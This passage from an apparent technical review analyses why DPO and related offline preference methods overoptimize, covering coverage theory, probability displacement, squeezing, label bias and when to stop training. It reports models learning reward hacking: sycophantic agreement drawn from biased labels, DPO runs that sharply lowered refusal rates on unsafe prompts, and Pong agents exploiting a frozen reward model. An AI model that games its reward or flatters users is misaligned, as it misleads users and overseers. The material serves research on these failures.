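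DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but its loss does not rule out the second policy. If the reference is $(0.49, 0.49, 0.02)$, the first policy is 0.02 nats away from it and the second about 3.7 nats. Online training would sample $y_3$ from the second policy and penalize the shift toward it. DPO never samples $y_3$, and $\beta$ only scales the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The derivation of DPO gives a single best policy for each reward function, but these labels don't determine the reward of $y_3$.

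The contradictory labels give the loss an exact minimum, but the problem also occurs without them. When the labels agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and many different policies still have the same loss at every level, as in the example with 40% and 4%.

This argument shows that a policy can have a low loss and still be bad, but training may not find such a policy, because it starts from the reference and takes small steps, and a neural network can't adjust $10^{94}$ probabilities independently. Experiments are needed to determine which of the equally low-loss solutions training reaches.

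### Where the probability goes

Rafailov and colleagues tested this in an environment small enough to track every possible sequence. The policy makes three choices in a row, each from three options, so there are 27 sequences. They trained a small recurrent network on three demonstrations, then on a single comparison that favoured one of the demonstrations over another. For the loss, they tried DPO, IPO (which uses a squared loss to target a fixed gap between the two responses) and SLiC (which stops widening the gap once it is large enough).

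All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability onto a few sequences outside the data, and the sequences compared in the data could lose most of their probability. The trends were similar for $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. DPO's results varied between runs with the same settings. The preferred sequence kept much of its probability in one run, but three further runs spread the probability differently. This variation is expected if the loss has many solutions.

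The experiment uses a single comparison to exaggerate the shortage of data. A real preference dataset has thousands of comparisons, which all constrain the same network. The environment also has no true reward, so the experiment shows that probability moved to unseen sequences, but not that these were worse.

Probability shifts in a similar way in language models. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, on test data as well as training data. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. It classes the fall as benign if the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Catastrophic cases occurred even in training on one prompt with single-token responses. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the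 tokens that gained the most probability often had the opposite meaning. For example, training a policy to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" more likely.

Some displacement of probability away from the preferred responses is necessary if the best answer isn't in the dataset. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) built an artificial problem with 100 possible responses, each described by 16 numbers that determined its reward. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. DPO and online reinforcement learning both made the preferred responses less likely on average and the unseen best response more likely, which is what a developer would want.

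They then removed the features that responses shared. This second version had 500 responses with random rewards, and the comparisons covered half of them, so the data held no information about the other half. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen responses. Whether displacement helps therefore depends on how well the policy generalizes from recorded responses to new ones. Language models do share features between responses, so the second version is too pessimistic a model of them. But some of those features, such as the similarity in meaning between "No" and "Never", can lead the policy to generalize wrongly.

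### How much coverage DPO needs

Song and colleagues also proved how much coverage DPO needs for a guarantee. They assume that the reference policy generated the recorded responses. The requirement, called *global coverage*, is that some constant $C$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every policy, prompt and response. One possible policy always gives the same response, so the reference must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$.

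Suppose there are three responses and the reference policy never produces $y_3$, so global coverage fails. Suppose also that DPO has learned the rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ almost perfectly, but both implicit rewards are too low by a small amount $\delta$. The best policy divides all its probability between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The trained policy gives each of them only $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times as much and gives the rest to $y_3$. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, $y_3$ gets about 9.5%. Because the reference policy never produces $y_3$, the trained policy's KL divergence from it is infinite, and the KL-penalized objective that DPO was meant to maximize is minus infinity, however small $\delta$ is.

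Online training needs the reference to cover only the policies within a certain KL of it. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, a policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward by moving away from the reference, so the best policy's KL is at most $2R'/\beta$. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20 nats. If both methods learn the rewards of recorded responses equally well, the guarantee for online training is never worse than DPO's and can be much better.

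The infinite loss can't happen with an ordinary language model, which gives every response a nonzero probability. But a 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 10% under the reference has a probability of $10^{-100}$. The constant $C$ must then be at least $10^{100}$, so a guarantee that grows in proportion to $C$ is too loose to be useful. DPO may still work well in such a case, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

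The online guarantee has limits too. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a modest KL divergence from the reference can still make some response exponentially more likely than the reference does. The guarantee also depends on an accurate reward model. Without one, online training can do worse than offline DPO, as it did in the study by Sun and colleagues. The theorem compares worst cases, so it neither contradicts nor predicts that result.

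One experiment supports the mechanism behind the theorem. When Song and colleagues added a KL penalty measured on the policy's own unlabelled responses, the KL of a 1.4-billion-parameter summarization model fell from about 45 to 27 nats, and its win rate rose from 42% to 46%. DPO's loss on recorded responses had evidently left much of the policy's movement unconstrained.

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives a more favourable result. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the responses the best policy would give, but it also assumes that all log-probabilities are bounded and that one policy available to the training method, $\pi^{*}$, fits the expected labels on every possible pair. A trained policy $\pi$ whose loss is nearly as low as possible then has a small $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\|\pi)$. If this KL is 0.05 and $\pi^{*}$ gives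 only good responses, $\pi$ gives bad ones at most $1-e^{-0.05}$, or about 5%, of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues also treat early stopping as a limit on the policies that training can reach. A short run from the reference policy can reach only some of the policies with equal loss, which may be why DPO often works despite having so many solutions. Longer training can reach more of these policies.

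However, their benchmark $\pi^{*}$ is the policy that best fits the labels, so good coverage keeps the trained policy close to $\pi^{*}$ even if the labels are wrong.

### Chance errors on rare responses

Chance error does little harm when it affects all responses equally, but is more dangerous when a few responses have far fewer labels than the rest. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes how a poor response can then look good by chance, and how a good one can look bad.

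To show the first, they use three possible responses. The true reward of $y_1$ is 1 and that of $y_3$ is 0. Each of the $N$ comparisons is between $y_1$ and $y_3$ with probability $1/N$, and otherwise between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The probability that $y_3$ appears exactly once is $(1-1/N)^{N-1}$, which is at least $1/e$. By the Bradley–Terry formula, $y_3$ wins that comparison with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 27%. The probability that both things happen is therefore at least

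$$\frac{1}{e(1+e)}\approx 0.099.$$

The policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\theta}$, with a separate parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 for each response. The proof sets the parameters for $y_1$ and $y_2$ to their correct values, so training only has to find the one for $y_3$. The single label on $y_3$ is wrong, and a higher parameter for $y_3$ always fits that label better, so DPO raises it to the maximum.

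In one version, $y_2$ has a true reward of 1, and the reference is already the best available policy. The reference gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ about 42% each and $y_3$ about 16%. After training, each has a probability of one third. The true reward drops from 0.84 to 0.67, while the policy fits the labels better. This is reward hacking, even though every response is in the dataset.

In another version, $y_2$ has a true reward of 0 and the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability. DPO then raises the true reward from 0.33 to 0.42, though it could have reached 0.58. Rashidinejad and Tian call this reward hacking because they measure the shortfall from the best available policy. Under the definition used here, it counts as a missed improvement rather than reward hacking.

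In the second failure, $y_3$ is the only good response, and the reference model already gives it a probability of 58%. It again appears in only one comparison, which it loses by chance. DPO cuts its probability to one third, so the true reward falls from 0.58 to 0.33.

The proofs cover several variants of DPO. SimPO drops the reference policy and adjusts for response length. χPO replaces the KL penalty with a stricter one. DPO+SFT adds a term that raises the probability of preferred responses. IPO sets the target gap with a parameter $\tau$.

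| Failure | Shortfall from best policy | Methods covered |
|---|---:|---|
| A poor response looks good by chance | over 0.15 | DPO, IPO and SimPO at any setting; χPO with $\beta\le 1/3$ |
| A good response looks bad by chance | over 0.1 | DPO, DPO+SFT and SimPO at any setting; χPO with $\beta\le 1$; IPO with $\tau\le 1$ |

Each result holds for at least one such three-response problem, with a probability of at least 0.099.

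Keeping the policy close to the reference doesn't prevent either failure. The final policy was only about 0.1 nats from the reference in the version where the true reward fell from 0.84 to 0.67, and about 0.12 nats away in the second failure. KL doesn't measure how many comparisons support a change. A response that the reference already gives fairly often can be made more common with only a small increase in KL, even if the only evidence for it is one mistaken label. Raising $\beta$ doesn't change DPO's solution here, because no other label favors another response over $y_3$.

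χPO has a published guarantee against overoptimization, but it assumes that the reference policy generated the data. These examples break that assumption, as developers do when they train on preference data from other models.

Rashidinejad and Tian argue that their result is stronger than earlier ones, including Song and colleagues', because it uses bounded rewards and the probability of failure doesn't shrink toward zero. But they keep that probability constant by making $y_3$ rarer as the dataset grows. If developers collected more comparisons without changing how they chose them, $y_3$ would appear more often and the error would usually disappear.

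The examples are realistic in one respect, which is that many preference datasets include each response in only one comparison, so almost every response is as poorly covered as $y_3$. A neural network normally makes up for this by learning from similar responses. If one label wrongly favours a rude answer, hundreds of other labels on rude answers can outweigh it. In the examples, every response has its own parameter, so labels on similar responses can't outweigh a wrong one. The examples therefore best describe rare kinds of response, such as an exploit that appears once in a large dataset.

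The guaranteed damage is also small on average. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a 9.9% chance of losing 0.15 is an expected loss of about 0.015. Widespread harm would require many labels to be wrong in the same direction, which rarely happens when errors are independent and random.

### Flattery in the labels

Labels that share a bias push a policy in the same direction. If labellers consistently prefer flattering answers, the policy can learn to flatter them from responses that are well represented in the data, without extrapolating or fitting chance errors in the labels.

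In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for this bias in three sets of human comparisons. They used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user or validated the user's views. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from different models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three datasets.

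Training can amplify a modest preference. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, or 1.43 times as often as it lost. If the responses differed only in agreeableness and DPO fitted this preference exactly, the odds of the more agreeable response would rise by a factor of $(35.5/24.9)^{10}$, or about 35, with $\beta=0.1$, and would about double with $\beta=0.5$.

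Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. On valid factual claims, where agreeing was usually right, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The bias therefore depends on the topic and on how the labels were collected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery.

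A policy can also learn the wrong behaviour from accurate labels. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, labellers will rightly prefer answers that agree with them, and the policy may learn to agree with users whether or not they are right. Checking the labels one by one would not reveal this problem, because each label is correct.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) also found a mixed pattern in 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other preference datasets. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

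The effect on trained models is less clear. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training, using three benchmarks for flattery and excessive agreement. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, where the average rise was 4.2 percentage points. In some others it lowered the score. For example, Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers under pressure less often after preference training (45.1%, down from 50.9%).

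Most of the flattery was already there after supervised training on demonstrations, before any training on preference labels. That stage alone raised scores on the social flattery benchmark by 27 to 35 points. Demonstrations are also fixed data, but copying flattery from them isn't the same as exploiting preference labels, and the study is evidence against a large effect from such exploitation.

The largest increase from preference training was in how often Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions, which rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. That roughly doubles the odds of agreement, far less than a factor of 35. Yang and colleagues studied models trained on different preference data, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But real responses differ in much more than agreeableness, and developers usually stop training long before the policy fits the labels exactly.

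## What longer training on the same data does

If every label on a pair favours the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens, but it never reaches zero. How far the policy moves therefore depends on how long training lasts.

### One pair, trained without end

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and every label prefers the same one. The policy has one adjustable score for each response, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Let $u$ be the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, which equals the log of their probability ratio. Training starts at $u = 0$, and the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta u)$.

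Under gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the preferred score rises at the rate $\beta/(1+e^{\beta u})$ and the rejected score falls equally fast. The gap therefore grows at

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{2\beta}{1+e^{\beta u}}.$$

Multiplying by $1+e^{\beta u}$ and integrating from $u=0$ gives

$$u+\frac{e^{\beta u}-1}{\beta}=2\beta t.$$

Here $t$ is roughly the number of training steps times the learning rate. The right-hand side grows without limit, so $u$ must too. Once $\beta u$ is large, the exponential dominates and $u$ grows roughly as the logarithm of $t$.

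| Training time $t$ | $u$ at $\beta=0.1$ | $u$ at $\beta=0.5$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 29.0 | 12.4 |
| 10,000 | 52.8 | 17.0 |
| 100,000 | 76.0 | 21.6 |

At $t=1{,}000$, the odds in favour of the preferred response are about 4 trillion to one with $\beta=0.1$ and about 240,000 to one with $\beta=0.5$. Raising $\beta$ slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

If the labels for a pair disagreed, $u$ would stop growing. With the 90% preference from the earlier example, it would settle at about 22 for $\beta=0.1$. But a pair with only one label can't show disagreement, so $u$ has no such limit.

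The drift does no harm in this example if the label is right, because the better response ends up with nearly all the probability. Adding a third response with its own score would not change this, since the loss never changes that score while the preferred response's score keeps rising. In a neural network, however, the same weights determine the probabilities of all responses, so an update on one pair also affects responses that nobody compared. The calculation shows that the updates never stop, but which other responses they affect depends on the shared weights.

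### A loss with a finite target

Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced IPO, a DPO variant that removes this endless push, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they argued that dropping the separate reward model also drops a source of restraint, so DPO can produce a policy that always gives the same response.

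IPO maximizes the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from the data, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out that this probability can't exceed 1, whereas a reward can grow without limit and outweigh the KL penalty.

In the two-response example, suppose the data contain both responses equally often. The preferred response beats a random draw three quarters of the time, counting a tie with itself as half a win, and the rejected response wins one quarter of the time. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of its win probability divided by $\tau$, then rescales them to add up to one. The resulting gap is $(3/4-1/4)/\tau=1/(2\tau)$, and the IPO loss is the squared distance from it:

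$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(u-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the target gap is 5. Gradient flow gives a gap of $u=5(1-e^{-4t})$, which is within 2% of the target by $t=1$, so further training hardly changes it.

IPO's finite target can leave the policy favouring the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO adds the same margin to whatever gap the reference policy already has. If the reference favours the rejected response by 8 nats, a margin of 5 leaves the policy favouring it by 3, even at zero loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO also shares a weakness with DPO, since both control the gap between two responses but not how far each one moves from the reference.

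### A peak before the end of the first pass

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues measured how this drift affects language models. They trained three Pythia models, an open family built for research, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained each model with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$, for 63 combinations in total. Each run made one pass over the data, known as an epoch. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset and judged which were better.

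All three losses produced the hump-shaped curve of overoptimization. Most of the loosely constrained runs did best about 25% of the way through the epoch. Their win rates then fell while KL kept rising.

A quarter of an epoch is about 23,000 comparisons, or 180 updates at the batch size used. The learning rate was still rising during the first 150 of those updates, so the decline began soon after it reached its maximum. The researchers saved only a few versions of each model, so the true performance peaks may lie somewhat earlier or later. But the policy had not yet been trained on any comparison twice, so repetition of the data could not have caused the decline.

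Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it. DPO and SLiC performed similarly, but IPO generally kept KL lower and declined less. At the largest size, IPO showed little or no overoptimization. This fits the one-pair calculation. The version of IPO tested has a target gap of $1/\beta$, or 10 at $\beta=0.1$, whereas DPO's gap passes 29 and keeps growing.

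A win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the peak of any single run is uncertain. The pattern is more convincing because it recurred across losses and model sizes. DPO and SLiC also produced it in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. The shape of the curve is less certain. The formula from the 2022 gold-reward experiment fitted much better than a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well.

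### Longer answers

With longer training, a model may learn to exploit a preference for length. Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which DPO-trained models wrote longer and longer responses as training continued, although their win rate stopped improving after a certain point. Labellers often prefer a longer answer because it contains more, but a policy can learn to add words without adding content. Xiao and colleagues list length and style among the shortcuts that policies exploit under both DPO and RLHF.

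The policy was evidently exploiting something besides length. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the training objective for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the trade-off between KL and win rate changed, but overoptimization remained and may even have become worse.

They also measured how much of the implicit reward length could explain. For the policy's own responses $y$ to held-out prompts, they fitted

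$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\varepsilon,$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length, $\gamma$ is the fitted slope and $\varepsilon$ is whatever length does not explain. Length explained much more of the variation in the smallest model than in the two larger ones.

Length also explained more in the tightly constrained runs, which is surprising if length exploitation is expected to grow with distance from the reference. The researchers suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference, relies on the simplest feature that predicts the labels. If so, a tight constraint can restrain the policy overall while making length a larger part of what it learns. The regression doesn't show that these policies wrote the longest answers, because a simple relationship can also hold among short answers.

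### The training loss gives no warning

Developers usually watch the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward, which is the share of pairs in which the reward ranks the preferred response higher. Rafailov and colleagues could not tell from either measure which policies wrote better summaries. Accuracy had little or no relationship with win rate for DPO and SLiC. The relationship was weakly positive for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among IPO models of the same size.

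They offer a possible explanation based on how a policy values a partly written response. In DPO, the value of a partial response depends on all the ways it could continue, including continuations that nobody compared, and a small $\beta$ gives the best-looking ones more weight. Suppose two continuations are equally likely under the reference and have implicit rewards of 1 and 0. The combined value is

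$$\beta\log\left(\tfrac12 e^{1/\beta}+\tfrac12\right),$$

which is about 0.62 at $\beta=1$ and 0.93 at $\beta=0.1$. If the reward of 1 is an error on an unseen continuation, the loosely constrained policy treats the partial response as almost that good. The loss can therefore be low on recorded responses while the policy steers toward a bad ending. This account is consistent with the experiments, but the researchers did not test it separately.

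### When preferred responses become less likely

A drop in the probability of the preferred responses is not a reliable warning sign, because under DPO this probability usually falls even while the policy improves. Before preference training, developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, so these resemble the reference's own output. Their average implicit reward, divided by $\beta$, is then approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which becomes negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against this quantity, the win rate first rose and then declined, as it had against the usual KL.

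The outcome depends on which responses gain the lost probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and their co-workers tested this with unsafe prompts, which a model should refuse. They had two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two responses to every prompt. They labelled refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to choose the better response when both refused or both complied. They then trained each model with DPO on the comparisons between its own responses.

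Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% before training to 54.8% after, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. This is reward hacking under the definition used here, because the models fitted the labels better but refused less often, when the labels were meant only to teach refusal. Stale data can't explain how the reward hacking began, because the models had written the responses themselves.

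Similarity between the responses does explain it. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in favour of a nearly identical one. This can make an opposite answer more likely because of how training changes the model's internal state. In a model that represents each token as a vector, training on a single-token pair moves that state toward the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected token's. Other tokens gain probability according to how well their vectors line up with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

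Suppose "No" is $(-1,0)$, "Never" is $(-1.2,1)$ and "Yes" is $(1,0)$, where the first number represents agreement and the second emphasis. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction $(0.2,-1)$. The first number is positive because "Never" is the stronger denial, so the update favours "Yes" over tokens that express disagreement or emphasis. These vectors are invented for illustration, but the effect in real models can be large. In the single-prompt experiments, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01.

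For full responses, the researchers derived a similarity score that can identify risky pairs before training. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum over the rejected one. The score, called CHES, is

$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2,$$

the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of $H_w$. A high score means that the model represents the responses similarly. When the researchers trained on groups of 512 comparisons with different scores, the preferred responses lost most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of the final internal vectors predicted this.

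Keeping only the 5% of refusal comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but above that the refusal rate dropped again. The damage to the policy from a long run therefore depends partly on which comparisons are repeated. Adding a supervised term that raises the probability of preferred responses also prevented the drop, though it increased refusals less than filtering did.

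Displacement is often harmless outside such cases. The researchers point out that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models. Refusals are unusually vulnerable to displacement because a moderately safe model tends to produce two refusals for the same prompt.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how each update on one example changes the probabilities of others, and concluded that running DPO for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely. They call the mechanism the *squeezing effect*. Lowering the probability of a rejected response also lowers the probability of nearly every other response, and concentrates it on the response that the policy already favours most.

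The effect follows from how scores become probabilities. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of a rejected response $l$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_l=-\eta(1-\pi_l),\qquad \Delta z_j=\eta\,\pi_j\quad\text{for } j\ne l.$$

Every response except the rejected one gains score in proportion to its current probability, so the favourite gains most. Suppose the favourite has 79%, an ordinary alternative 20% and the rejected response 1%. One large step with $\eta=1$ raises the favourite to 87.5% and cuts the alternative to 12.3%, although no label marked the alternative as worse. If the rejected response starts with 50%, the favourite with 30% and the alternative with 20%, the same step raises the alternative to about 26%. Squeezing is worst when the rejected response was already unlikely, because lowering its probability frees little for the other responses.

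*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, also attributes squeezing to such "easy negatives". DPO's loss measures change from the reference model, so a rejected response that the reference almost never produces gets the same initial push as a common one.

The one-pair calculation shows no squeezing because the upward push on the preferred response exactly cancels these side effects. This requires both responses to be alternatives at the same point in the text. Real responses are sequences of tokens that soon diverge. DPO then pushes down the rejected response's tokens after words that the preferred response doesn't contain, where no upward push cancels the side effects. These can then affect the preferred response too, because the model uses the same weights for both.

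In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network, small enough to track completely, for 2,000 epochs. It assigned probabilities to 10 responses for each of four prompts, and all the preference labels were correct. At first, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later, the preferred responses also became less likely, and the probability moved to responses that appeared in no comparison. The researchers designed the model to amplify these effects, so the timing doesn't apply to language models, but the experiment shows that accurate labels alone don't prevent preferred responses from becoming less likely late in training.

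Their explanation of the decline is less convincing. They calculate that the loss is far more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the preferred one's, 500 times more if the probabilities are 0.1% and 50%. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the same ratio and call it the root cause of several of DPO's weaknesses, including its tendency to favour unseen responses. But training adjusts the network's scores rather than its probabilities directly, and the pushes on the two responses' scores are equal and opposite, as in the one-pair calculation and in Ma and colleagues' own formula for a DPO update. The imbalance comes largely from measuring sensitivity to probabilities instead of scores, so it can't explain the decline without an account of what the responses share.

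### Zephyr's three epochs

The widely used *Zephyr* recipe provides contrary evidence. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, one of the strongest open models of its size at the time, on about 200,000 dialogues. They then ran DPO with $\beta=0.1$ on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses rated by GPT-4.

After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked the training pairs perfectly, a clear sign of overfitting, but more training still improved its scores on two benchmarks. After one epoch, it scored 7.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and beat a fixed baseline model on 86.1% of the prompts in AlpacaEval, a test of single answers. The released version, trained for three epochs, scored 7.34 and 90.6%.

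Gentler updates don't obviously explain why Zephyr's results differed from those of the Pythia runs. Both studies used the same peak learning rate, and Zephyr's three epochs took about 6,000 updates, compared with about 720 in a full Pythia run. However, each Zephyr update used a quarter as many comparisons, and Zephyr's learning rate declined during training.

The constraint is a more likely reason. The early peaks occurred in the loosely constrained Pythia runs, while Zephyr used DPO's common default for $\beta$. Because the drift is logarithmic, the second and third epochs also move the policy less than the first. In the one-pair calculation with $\beta=0.1$, the gap reaches 29 at $t=1{,}000$ and only about 40 at $t=3{,}000$.

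The starting model matters too. Mistral was far more capable than the Pythia model of nearly the same size, and better models may generalize from preferences in more useful ways. Tunstall and colleagues also found that longer DPO training made the model worse when they had first fine-tuned it on the dialogues for more than one epoch. The same number of DPO epochs can therefore help or harm a model, depending on its earlier training.

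The choice of judge may explain part of the gain. GPT-4 labelled the preference data for Zephyr and also scored both benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours long answers and models trained on its own output, and a policy trained on its labels could learn to satisfy those biases. In the Pythia study, people labelled the summaries and a GPT-4 model judged the results, so the policy had less opportunity to learn the judge's biases.

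The Zephyr team also did not test safety, and benchmarks of helpfulness would not show a fall in refusals like the one in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their longest run was three epochs, so a peak may come later in training.

These explanations are compatible, and neither study separates them. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different values of $\beta$ for many epochs, save checkpoints often, and have both GPT-4 and people who did not label the data rate the responses. If people's ratings fell while GPT-4's kept rising, the use of GPT-4 as the judge would explain much of Zephyr's gain. If both kept rising at $\beta=0.1$ but fell at much smaller values, the constraint would be the better explanation.

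### When to stop

Larger models may tolerate more training, but there is little evidence for this. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to go beyond 6.9 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter DPO runs by Sun and colleagues lasted only one epoch. Size also doesn't protect against every effect. In the single-prompt experiments of *Unintentional Unalignment*, training models to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B but only to 0.77 in the much smaller Gemma-2B.

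*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to updates that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimizer that avoids such updates. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that weakens the downward push on rejected responses. A developer who uses either method still has to decide when to stop training.

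The best stopping point was a quarter of an epoch for some Pythia runs and three epochs for Zephyr, so a fixed number of epochs is a poor rule for when to stop training. A low loss or perfect accuracy on the training pairs is no better as a signal. It is more reliable to save the policy often, starting well before the end of the first epoch, have each version answer held-out prompts, and keep the one with the best answers. This requires new responses and judgments, although the policy never trains on them.

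It also requires more judgments than these studies used. If each version is tested on separate prompts, a 3-point difference in win rate near 50% needs about 2,100 prompts per version to be statistically significant, and the Pythia experiments used 256. Reusing the same prompts for every version reduces that number, but choosing among many versions on one small set favours whichever scored well by chance. The judge should also be independent of the labels, because a shared bias could hide the decline and lead the developer to stop too late.

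## The case for fresh labels, and what repeated rounds show

One explanation for overoptimization attributes it mostly to stale data. Once the policy has moved away from the recorded responses, nobody corrects the proxy's errors about the policy's new responses. On this view, the remedy is to keep sampling responses from the current policy and have people or a trusted judge label them.

Training makes this remedy more effective by making exploits common enough to find. The trick in the earlier example appears in one of every 10,000 responses, so labellers who compare 1,000 pairs have only about an 18% chance of seeing it. If training raises its frequency to 20%, about 320 of the next 1,000 pairs will contain one response with the trick and one without it. If labellers recognize the trick, they will reject it in those pairs, but if they fall for it and prefer it, the same procedure will teach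 the policy to use it even more.

### Pong rallies and frozen reward models

The oldest evidence comes from agents that learned video games and simulated robotics tasks from human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The agent played and learned to raise its predicted reward while the contractors compared clips of its play and the reward model trained on every comparison collected so far.

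In one variant, the researchers trained the reward model offline, without comparisons from the agent's later play. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. An untrained agent misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. The reward model would then have learned to penalize losing points but not to reward winning them. The agent still improved on its early play, but its reward model gave it no incentive to improve further.

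*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested the approach on nine games. The agents first imitated human demonstrations and then trained for 50 million steps. In the runs with the most labels, annotators supplied 500 at the start and another 6,300 during training. In most runs, the annotator was a program that compared clips by their game score, so its labels were correct by design. Reward hacking persisted only when the researchers froze the preference feedback. When labeling continued, clips of an exploit could reach the annotator and be marked down.

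Fresh labels alone weren't enough in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that are hard to explore. Agents made no progress in either game without demonstrations, because the annotator could compare only what the agent did, and random exploration rarely produced anything worth preferring. In Private Eye, agents trained with preference labels did much worse than agents trained only by imitation, unless the researchers also used the demonstrations as examples of preferred play.

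In both studies, the agent kept playing whether or not new labels arrived, so only the labels could become stale. In offline preference learning, the responses become stale too. Stale labels and stale responses need separate tests because generating new responses costs much less than collecting new human labels.

### Fresh responses with old labels

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how stale responses affect language models. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" model on human comparisons, had it relabel the same comparisons, and treated its labels as the truth. In the offline runs, the policy trained on these pairs with the IPO loss. In the online runs, a 770-million-parameter proxy model learned to predict the gold labels. The policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, the proxy chose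 the better one, and the policy trained on that pair with the same loss.

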